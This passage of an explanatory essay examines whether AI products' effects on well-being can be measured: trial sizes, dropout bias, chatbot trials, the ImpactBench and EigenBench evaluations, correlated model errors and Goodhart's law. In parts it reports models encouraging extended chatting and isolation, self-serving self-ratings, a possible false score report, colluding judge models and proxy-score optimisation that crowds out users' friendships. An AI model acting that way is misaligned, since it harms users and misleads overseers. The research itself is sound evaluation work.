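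On the net reading, the phrase applies to losses as strictly as to gains. Suppose the developer adds a weekly prompt that reminds users to check whether they qualify for simpler forms. Reading it takes one second, and some users save as much time as Ana does, just over 17 hours a year. Across a million users, reading the prompt takes about 14,400 hours a year, so it has to help at least 834 of them to save more time than it takes. With a cut-off at one minute a week, the developer could ignore the delay and count the prompt as a benefit even if it helped only Ana.

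## The smallest change a study can detect

A developer who accepts that a gain of 0.01 points counts still has to show that the gain happened. People's life satisfaction rises and falls for many reasons, so the averages of two randomly chosen groups would differ a little even if neither had the assistant. A trial can detect the assistant's effect only if that effect is large enough compared with these chance differences.

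### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the developer randomly gives the assistant to *n* people, withholds it from another *n*, and later compares the groups' average life satisfaction. Individual answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points, which is a measure of how far they typically lie from the average. High and low answers partly cancel out, so averages vary much less than individual answers do. The typical chance difference between the two averages, called the standard error, is

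standard error = SD × √(2/n)

With 250 people in each group, it is 0.18 points.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. This requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that size, half of all trials would miss it through bad luck. For 80% of trials to find it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. A trial's chance of finding an effect is its power, and the effect it has an 80% chance of finding is commonly called its minimum detectable effect:

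minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the size of the trial:

people per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

Because the effect is squared, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

| True gain in life satisfaction | People per group | People per group with an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 63 | 32 |
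| 0.5 points | 250 | 130 |
| 0.1 points | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 points | 628,000 | 320,000 |

A simple trial would need about 1.26 million people to detect the gain the developer claims, but the assistant has only 1,000,000 users. If all of them took part, the smallest effect the trial could detect would be 0.011 points, slightly more than the claimed gain.

The right-hand column assumes that the developer also surveyed everyone before the trial, and that these answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones. The earlier answers then predict 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the later ones. Adjusting for them leaves 51% of the variance, so the trial needs 51% as many people.

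Surveying each person more often helps further. If any two of a person's answers correlate at 0.7, four surveys before the trial and four after it would reduce the 628,000 to about 90,000. But people get tired of surveys, and when some stop answering, that creates a problem a larger trial can't solve.

A trial that is too small can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends working out the smallest effect that could reach significance in a given study. With 250 people per group, that effect is 0.35 points. If the assistant's true effect is 0.01, about 5% of such trials will produce a significant result, hardly more than if it had no effect. These results will all be at least 35 times the true size, and more than four in ten will show harm.

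### Advertisers have the same problem

Companies have had this problem with advertising, even though the outcome is money and the records are excellent. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could run from a 50% loss to a 50% profit.

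Small changes in sales are hard to detect because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few buy a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend an average of $10 each during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100, and the adverts cost 10 cents per person. If half of any extra sales is profit, the campaign breaks even when it raises sales by 20 cents per person. Distinguishing that campaign from one that does nothing takes about 3.9 million people per group. Distinguishing a 50% return from breaking even takes 15.7 million per group, because the difference in sales is only 10 cents per person. Lewis and Rao similarly estimate that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

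*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that an effect that is small compared with the noise can still be profitable. Similarly, if the assistant costs £26 per user a year, then at the Treasury's price of £13,000 per WELLBY it is worth buying if it raises life satisfaction by 0.002 points. Like the 10 cents in the advertising example, this is a thousandth of the standard deviation, so detecting it would also take 15.7 million people per group. A loss of 0.002 points would be just as hard to detect, although a million users would lose 2,000 WELLBYs a year.

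### Why more people don't cure bias

Larger trials reduce chance differences but not systematic errors. Suppose the assistant has no effect on satisfaction, but an extra 1% of the people who have it find it annoying and ignore the final survey. If these people are 1 point less satisfied than the rest, the average among those who respond is 0.01 points higher, which equals the effect the developer claims.

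With 500,000 people per group, this false gain is 2.5 standard errors, so about 70% of trials would show a statistically significant benefit. With 5,000,000 per group, practically all would. The same effect would appear if one user in a hundred gave an 8 instead of a 7 out of gratitude that the assistant was free.

The economist David Lee proposed a way to calculate how much uneven dropout could bias a result. If 91% of one group and 90% of the other finish, an analyst removes people from the first group until the completion rates match, once by removing those with the highest scores and once by removing those with the lowest. Assuming that treatment never makes anyone less likely to finish, the true effect on people who would finish either way lies between the two results, apart from chance error. If life satisfaction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, this gap could shift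 the estimate by up to 0.06 points in either direction. Uneven dropout alone could therefore produce the 0.01-point effect the developer claims, however many people took part.

### How large a difference matters to people

Whether a study can detect a difference is separate from whether the difference matters to anyone. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) advises researchers to consider both the smallest effect that would interest them and the smallest that would be statistically significant. Health researchers often estimate the smallest effect of interest by asking patients. In an anchor-based method, people fill in a questionnaire twice and then say whether they feel worse, the same, a little better or much better than the first time. The average change in score among those who say "a little better" is an estimate of the smallest important difference.

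Anvari and Lakens brought the method to psychology in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*. They look for the smallest change in a score at which people say they feel different. Suppose scores rose by an average of 0.6 points among the assistant's users who say they are "a little" more satisfied, and by 0.1 among those who report no change. The smallest important difference would be 0.6 points, or 0.5 after subtracting the second group's increase.

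A common shortcut is to treat half a standard deviation as the smallest important difference. In 2003 Geoffrey Norman and two colleagues reviewed studies of patients' quality of life and found that most estimates of that difference were close to this figure. They suggested that this reflects how finely people can tell states apart, which would link it to the just noticeable difference. On a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, the shortcut gives 1 point. A trial with 63 people per group could detect a gain of that size, and one with 628,000 per group could detect a gain of 0.01 points.

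The anchor relies on memory, like Ben's rating of his life a year ago, so it can be wrong in the same way. It also measures changes in individuals, so comparing it with a group average can be a mistake. If the average gain of 0.01 comes from one user in a hundred gaining a full point, the benefit to each of those users is important.

If a criterion counts changes "no matter how small", the smallest important difference is zero, and it is impossible to show that a product has no effect worth counting. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes equivalence tests, which researchers use to show that an effect is too small to matter. They choose a margin, such as 0.1 points either way, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. No interval is narrow enough to fit inside a margin of zero. A regulator who wants evidence that a chatbot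 does no harm therefore has to choose a margin, even if the metric has no cut-off.

### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on technology and well-being show how precise a study can be in practice. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off one of the two platforms before the 2020 American election. They randomly assigned 27% of participants to stay off for six weeks for $150, and the rest, the control group, to stay off for only the first week for $25. Because both groups were paid to quit for a time, they were less likely to drop out at different rates or answer differently to please the researchers.

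Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. Their combined score improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who quit Facebook and by 0.041 among those who quit Instagram. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the change was about as large as if 3.8% of people had said they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

These results come from 17,802 people in the Facebook trial and 13,480 in the Instagram trial. Allcott and colleagues report enough to calculate that the Facebook trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.04 standard deviations, and the Instagram trial about 0.05. The developer's 0.01 points is 0.005 standard deviations, so the Facebook trial would have needed about 75 times as many people to detect it reliably.

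Seven earlier trials of quitting social media were less precise, with confidence intervals 4.6 times as wide on average. Their weighted average effect was 0.11, almost twice the Facebook result. One trial with 140 people reported an effect of 0.47, about the smallest that a simple trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting. This fits the pattern of small trials overestimating the effects they detect, although the earlier trials also studied different people and platforms.

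Uneven dropout was a concern even here. People who quit for six weeks were about two percentage points more likely to finish the last survey. Using Lee's method, Allcott and colleagues could still rule out a zero effect on the combined score for Facebook, but not for Instagram. The Instagram result also stopped being significant after they adjusted for having tested 61 outcomes. Anyone scoring many AI products would need a similar adjustment, because testing 100 products with no effect would produce about five significant results by chance.

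Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effect without the experiment, by comparing heavy and light users in their data and by tracking the same people over time. Both methods did worse than the experiment. Their estimates were biased in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

The trials are less informative about people who would never join such a study. Meta showed 10.6 million Facebook users an invitation, and fewer than one in 500 joined the trial and met the conditions for the main analysis. The trial also mostly compared Facebook with other apps, since people who quit spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but only 9 fewer on all their phone apps combined.

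### Trials of AI chatbots

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The paper's first version reported that, after adjusting for time spent chatting, people with a voice chatbot ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4.

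That adjustment is risky because the voices made people chat for longer. Comparing people with equal chatting times means comparing, for example, unusually keen typists with ordinary voice users, which undoes some of the randomisation. The differences are also very small for groups of about 327. Loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.07 points even if the first and last surveys correlated at 0.9, and 0.12 if they correlated at 0.7. In a revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

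People who chose to chat for longer were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. But this kind of comparison proved unreliable for Facebook, since something like a break-up could make a person both lonelier and keener to chat. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't have detected a benefit or harm of chatbots themselves, however large. Ruan and colleagues point out this gap and find little research comparing chatbot use with abstaining.

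In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The people who had discussed a problem scored 0.02 lower than the control group on a well-being measure built from a set of questionnaires, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

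This trial handles dropout well, since about 95% of participants returned, at similar rates in every group. Its full title adds that the advice "does not improve" people's well-being, but the interval includes gains of up to 0.04. If one unit of the score is about one standard deviation, that is eight times the gain our developer claims. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 but not 0.05. The trial also compares advice with a chat about hobbies, so the difference would be zero if both kinds of conversation helped people equally.

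Two trials from 2026 compared people who had an AI system with people who had none or much less of it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports on a trial of an AI well-being tool for university students. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, and in a simple before-and-after study the whole drop would have been credited to the tool. Loneliness fell slightly faster among students with the tool. The difference was −0.05 on the study's scale, with an interval from about −0.10 to just below zero. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.07.

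In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite change by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.099 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). People in the two-week group also met others in person more often, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

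This is the most relevant trial for the paperwork assistant, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, as Ana does. But its headline result is weaker evidence than it appears. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3 and found one a third as large, just above the 0.088 needed for statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.05, only about one in five such trials would find a significant effect, and those trials would overstate its size.

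Dropout is the larger concern. In the two-week group, 85.9% of people answered the last survey of the trial period, compared with only 74.3% in the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn $80 for complying and the second only $5.71. If loneliness follows a bell curve, Lee's method implies that this gap could, in the worst case, shift a simple comparison of finishers by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice the reported effect. Using the earlier surveys would reduce this figure. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

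The trial found no significant effect on people's emotional state. Two weeks after it ended, those who had given up AI for longer were better off by an estimated 0.076 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. The trial could easily have missed an improvement as large as the one from quitting Facebook.

The table compares the smallest effects the trials could detect. A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, so multiplying the width of a trial's published interval by 0.71 gives a good estimate of the smallest effect it could detect. The figures for Fang and colleagues come from the sample-size rule instead.

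| Trial and outcome | Result, in SDs | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect | Multiple of the developer's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, emotional state without Facebook | +0.060 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Allcott and colleagues, emotional state without Instagram | +0.041 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Luettgau and colleagues, well-being after advice | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 | 0.08 | 16 |
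| Fang and colleagues, loneliness by type of chatbot | Not significant | Not calculated | 0.10 to 0.16 | 19 to 31 |
| Zhao and colleagues, loneliness without AI | −0.099 | −0.19 to −0.01 | 0.13 | 25 |

None of these trials could have confirmed or refuted an average gain of 0.01 points. The developer could instead measure a more direct effect of the assistant, such as the time people spend on paperwork each week. If that time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, about 35 people per group are enough to detect a saving of 20 minutes. The developer could then multiply the hours saved by an estimate of a free hour's effect on life satisfaction to get a figure in WELLBYs.

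That estimate would have to come from other studies, and any error in it would carry over into the result. The method also misses every effect that the developer didn't think to measure. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and a trial that only timed those tasks could not have detected any change in how lonely they were.

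## Whether different AI systems would give the same score

Converting hours saved into WELLBYs requires choosing which studies to rely on, and two AI systems could choose differently. Giving both systems the same data mostly requires access to it, and giving them the same procedure requires fixing every step in advance. Giving them the same definition of benefit is harder, because the systems or their makers have to agree on what makes Ben's life better. If the systems share all three, their scores should differ by much less than the 0.01 points that the developer claims.

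### Agreement about facts

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents can't disagree under certain conditions, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out in *The Complexity of Agreement*. The agents must be honest and start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If these conditions hold, their estimates are equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

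Suppose two AI systems estimate the chance that Ben will lose touch with his friends within a year, and both start from 50%. One reads his messages, which give the right signal 80% of the time, and the other reads his calendar, which does so 70% of the time. The messages suggest that he is drifting away and the calendar suggests that he isn't, so the first system estimates 80% and the second 30%. Once they exchange these estimates, each can work out which signal the other saw. If the two signals err independently, the odds that he will lose touch are (80 ÷ 20) × (30 ÷ 70), or 12 to 7, so both systems move to about 63%.

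With more complicated evidence, they may have to exchange new estimates many times. Aaronson proved that on a scale from 0 to 1, two agents with a common prior will agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of the order of

1 ÷ (δε²)

For agreement within 0.1 with 95% probability, this comes to 2,000 messages, up to a constant factor, and for agreement within 0.001, which corresponds to 0.01 points of life satisfaction, it comes to 20 million. The number doesn't depend on how much the agents know, and software could exchange that many messages. The calculations are harder, because Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with the precision required, and he concedes that it isn't practical.

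A common prior is also a demanding assumption. Aaronson points out that agents who share one must assign the same probabilities to every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which extends this kind of analysis to many agents without a common prior, calls the assumption very strong, since nobody can expect an AI system to share a prior with every person it deals with. Two AI systems trained on much the same text may come closer to sharing one. Even if they did, the theorem would guarantee only that they agree, and both could be wrong about Ben.

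The theorem also requires both systems to be estimating the same quantity. Suppose they agree on every fact about Ben but give his loneliness different weights, so that one scores his year at +0.5 and the other at −0.25. Each can predict the other's score exactly, but this gives neither a reason to change its own.

### What developers tell their models to count

Somebody therefore has to supply the values, and at present the developers do. Anthropic, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, asks them to consider users' deeper goals, autonomy and long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests. It accepts reliance on Claude that a user would endorse on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find other support in their life.

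OpenAI gives its models a narrower role in its Model Spec. In the versions from late 2025, models may consider the aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting their rules, but they must not act directly on their own idea of what benefits humanity unless instructed to. OpenAI also tells them to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

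Both firms would presumably object if the assistant encouraged Ben to replace his friends, but for different reasons. Anthropic's test of what a user would endorse on reflection resembles an informed-desire theory, so a model applying it has to guess what Ben would think if he knew his friends were giving up on him. OpenAI's rule about isolation seems closer to an objective-list theory, because it applies whether or not Ben minds being isolated. Neither document contains a unit, a baseline or a set of weights, so two models that followed them perfectly might agree that Ben should see his friends without being able to give a score.

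Levine (2026), in *Measuring AI Values*, objects that a constitution like Anthropic's serves the laboratory's interests and not humanity's. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's guidance that Claude should help people who rely on it for emotional support find other sources of support, since a firm that cared only about usage would want them to keep chatting. But the objection is a good reason not to let each firm define benefit for a common metric, because each could choose a definition that favours its own product.

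### One procedure for ten models

An outside group can instead put every firm's models through the same procedure. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps, using 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks, some of them newly submitted by outside experts. Each metric names one behaviour that a judge could observe in a conversation. A model passes one of the 460 positive metrics by showing a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and one of the 349 negative metrics by avoiding a harmful behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use.

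1. An AI model drafts each metric from an expert's submission or an existing benchmark, and researchers review it.
2. Another model writes three situations to test the metric and adapts each one to a teenager and an adult.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. It has a hidden aim of making the tested model fail, and it changes tactics if the model resists.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Its instructions leave out whether the behaviour counts as good or bad.

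Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations (809 × 6 × 10). The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for that. They did best on privacy and security and worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's thinking, only 16.3% of the time.

Some of the results are directly relevant to Ben. The models avoided inviting the user to keep chatting in only 1.7% of conversations. When one user complained about a sister's unwanted advice, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

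MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* stresses that the platform imposes no single weighting, but any ranking still needs weights. The table shows how often the four best models avoided harmful behaviour, first with every conversation weighted equally and then with every benchmark weighted equally.

| Model | Conversations count equally | Benchmarks count equally |
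|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 swap places even though no verdict has changed. The platform's one-page label for each model also includes an overall grade, 0.71 for Luna and 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 5. Each grade matches the share of all the model's conversations that it passed. Such an average gives good behaviour 57% of the weight and avoiding harm 43%, because there are 460 metrics for good behaviour and 349 for avoiding harm.

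### How reliable the verdicts are

Two judges who answer yes or no at random will often agree by luck, so researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues measure agreement among the experts with a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 and 0 mean the same things.

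| Who agrees with whom | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Luna with itself, over three runs | 88.3% | 0.731 |
| Luna with the majority of outside experts | 83.3% | 0.667 |
| Outside experts with one another, on four metrics | 44.4% to 73.3% | 0.121 to 0.538 |

The figure of 0.731 comes from running Luna three times on the same 240 conversations. Luna was fairly consistent, more so about harmful behaviour (0.815) than about desirable behaviour (0.653). This isn't evidence that another AI model would reach the same verdicts. ImpactBench has only one judge, so it produces one score for each conversation.

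The comparison with experts is encouraging but rests on little data. The panel had 19 members, and only four metrics had several reviewers each. Only those four could have a majority, so the 83.3% probably means that Luna matched the majority on 30 of 36 conversations. With so few conversations, the true rate could be between about 68% and 92%. The experts agreed least about whether a model had supported a user's learning step by step. If they split three to two on a conversation, matching the majority doesn't show that Luna was right.

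Even unanimous results can be misleading. On seven metrics about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the rubric and the judgements before attributing the failures to the models. The outside experts judged the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments.

The most important limit is that ImpactBench scores how models behave and, as its makers say, does not measure effects on people. The users in all 48,540 conversations were simulated, so by the criterion "what has changed for humans", those conversations did no good and no harm. The paperwork assistant could pass a metric for encouraging friendships every evening while Ben ignored its advice. Six-turn conversations also can't reveal a dependence that builds up over a year. Because the simulated users were trying to make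 the models fail, the failure rates don't show how often the same failures happen in ordinary use.

The same behaviour can even have opposite effects on different people. In *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, an account of the workshop where the project began, Erika contrasts a chatbot that validates someone who is grieving with one that validates someone's anxious misreading of a relationship.

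### When models are wrong together

A regulator who adds judges from other firms can trust the verdicts they all reach only if the judges make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same firm shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different firms and had different designs.

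Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted a job. This task is closer to judging a benefit, because reasonable people can disagree about the ratings. The errors of a typical pair of models from different firms, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65.

Suppose each AI system's typical error about Ben were 1 point. If five systems made independent errors, the typical error of their average would be 0.45 points. If their errors were correlated to the same degree, 0.65, the typical error of the average would be 0.85 points, and adding more systems could not bring it below 0.81.

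Majority voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes didn't show which one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

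Shared errors are also a concern when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same firm, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. ImpactBench's judge, Luna, was marking itself and Terra, and these two OpenAI models came top on both good and bad behaviour when all conversations counted equally. This doesn't show that Luna favoured OpenAI, but running the same conversations past a judge from another firm would be a sensible check.

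Models also share errors about life satisfaction. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict people's life satisfaction from details such as income, health and country, using survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical regression, which had the advantage of learning from most of the survey's real answers first.

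The models also erred in the same direction, which is more worrying. After adjusting for people's circumstances, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. All four models put most countries within half a point of the American level. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and rated people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average. They also treated income as equally important everywhere, although it affects satisfaction more in poorer countries. If Chen lived in one of those countries, all four models would undervalue his $300, and a regulator who compared their answers would find nothing wrong.

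One cause may be that models rely on the wording of a description. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the four models invented research that linked life satisfaction to things like hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. Three of them applied the invented findings to new descriptions in proportion to how similar the wording was. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

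### Models that judge one another

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, accept that judges will differ and try to extract a consensus from them. They write a constitution, a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness. Two models answer the same question, and a third, without knowing who wrote the answers, picks the one that fits the constitution better. From thousands of such choices they estimate Tᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that judge *i* places in model *j*. The score *t* of each model then has to satisfy

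tⱼ = t₁T₁ⱼ + t₂T₂ⱼ + … + tₙTₙⱼ

so a model with a higher score also counts for more as a judge. Suppose model 1 places 60% of its trust in its own answers and 40% in model 2's, while model 2 places 30% in model 1's and 70% in its own. A plain average would give them 0.45 and 0.55. The equation gives them 0.43 and 0.57.

This assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues find that plausible but admit that it may not hold for other traits, such as being plainspoken. To check that the method can produce a correct ranking when one exists, they had 15 models judge one another's answers to hard science questions without an answer key. The ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. For kindness, which has no answer key, they compared the models' judgements with people's and found that a model and a person differed about as much as two people did.

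A consensus can still be wrong when most judges share a mistake. According to Levine, who helped to develop EigenBench, the method gives less weight to models that disagree with the consensus. This helps against cheating. In one test with five colluding models and three honest ones, the honest models' scores stayed stable. But the same weighting could also reduce the influence of the one model that valued Chen's refund correctly.

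The experiments also show that a shared text does not guarantee consistent results. When Chang and colleagues told one model to play 20 different historical figures, the figures' interpretations of the same kindness constitution varied along a spectrum from secular to religious. The ranking of models also changed with the questions. Under the same constitution, Grok 4 ranked fourth of five models for kindness on questions from Reddit but second on questions that volunteers had written for AI assistants.

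Self-assessment was worse. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness, but the other method ranked it sixth of eight. Claude 4 Sonnet, which that method ranked third, gave itself the lowest score. If every AI system scored its own benefit to humans, the systems that rated themselves most generously would appear to do the most good.

Levine calls it a "category error" to collapse several values into one weighted number, because the weights fix the rate at which one value can replace another. The same objection applies to EigenBench, which also fixes a rate by averaging the criteria in each constitution equally.

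### Whether more capable systems would converge

If there is a truth about what is good for people, more capable AI systems might disagree less about it. Moral realists think there is. On their view, what is good for a person doesn't depend on what anyone approves of, so better reasoners should make fewer mistakes about it. In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree. AI systems from different firms can already reach the same results in mathematics, where they can check one another's proofs.

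Realism would also let Aumann's theorem apply to how good Ben's year was, because that would be a quantity the systems could estimate. They would still need a common prior. Suppose his year scores +1 if hedonism is true and −1 if friendship matters for its own sake. A system that assigns hedonism a 70% probability calculates an expected score of +0.4, and one that assigns it 30% calculates −0.4. Further facts about Ben won't resolve this difference, because both theories are compatible with the same survey answers and calendar. Philosophical argument might, though philosophers still disagree about which theory is true.

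Anti-realists deny that there is anything to converge on. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that what people have reason to value depends on the values they start from. On her view, a perfectly consistent being who cared only about causing pain would be making no mistake. If Street is right, two AI systems could reason flawlessly from different starting values and never agree on a score for Ben's year.

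Agreement among advanced systems would not be enough to settle the dispute, because they could agree as a result of learning from the same human writing, just as models choose the same wrong answers in exams. Agreement between systems trained on separate bodies of text, by firms with different aims, would be much better evidence for realism.

In their 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse conclude that society probably won't reach moral agreement that is widespread, accurate and strong enough to motivate people. If there are no moral facts, people who reflect carefully can reach different moral views. If there are moral facts, people may fail to find them, or find them and not care. MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in bargains between groups with different values.

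Their argument is about the aims of a whole civilisation, and scoring paperwork software requires much less agreement. Two AI systems could disagree about how many people should exist in the far future and still agree that Ana saved 17 hours.

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012, is a separate reason to doubt that different AI systems would give the same score. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that a system able to reason well about everything could also reconsider its goals. It could, but it would need some standard for judging them, and the most readily available one is the goals it already has.

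The thesis is about a system's goals, so it doesn't rule out agreement about human welfare. A system that didn't care about Ben could still work out how lonely he was and apply a fixed definition of benefit as accurately as a devoted friend could. It might then report a different number if a false score served its goals better. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agents are honest.

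## What happens when AI systems are trained to raise the score

A survey may describe the satisfaction of an assistant's users quite well as long as nothing depends on their answers. If the developer trains the assistant to raise the survey scores, training strengthens whatever behavior raises them, whether or not it makes anyone's life better. The scores can then be misleading even if the assistant never lies. This problem is often called Goodhart's law.

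### Why the goods left out of the score suffer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the problem into a theorem. Their model makes four main assumptions.

1. People value several things, and more of each is better.
2. The system's score covers only some of them.
3. All of them draw on shared, limited resources, such as time, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
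4. The system keeps changing things until the score is as high as it can go.

Suppose Ben divides ten free hours a week between his friends and the assistant, and the developer trains the assistant on how satisfied he says he is with their chats. As long as he spends any time with his friends, moving some of that time to chatting would raise the score, because his friends don't count towards it. The score can therefore reach its maximum only when he has no time left for them.

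Whether this harms Ben depends on what he gains in return. Suppose his benefit from each activity equals the square root of the weekly hours he spends on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

| Hours chatting | Hours with friends | Score (chats only) | Ben's welfare (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

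Ben's welfare rises with the score for the first five hours. After that, his welfare falls while the score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only the score can't tell where to stop. The tenth hour, for example, adds 0.16 to the score and lowers his welfare by 0.84.

Ben's loss is limited because he can't spend less than zero hours with his friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the loss can be larger. They prove that maximising the score eventually lowers welfare below any given level, provided that a good omitted from the score can fall far enough and that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or bad. The result doesn't depend on how the system maximises the score.

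In an example that illustrates the model, a content recommendation system affects four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the designers score only revenue and engagement, the system raises these two to about 7.1 each and the others drop to zero, for a total of 14.1. Scoring any other pair also ends in a loss.

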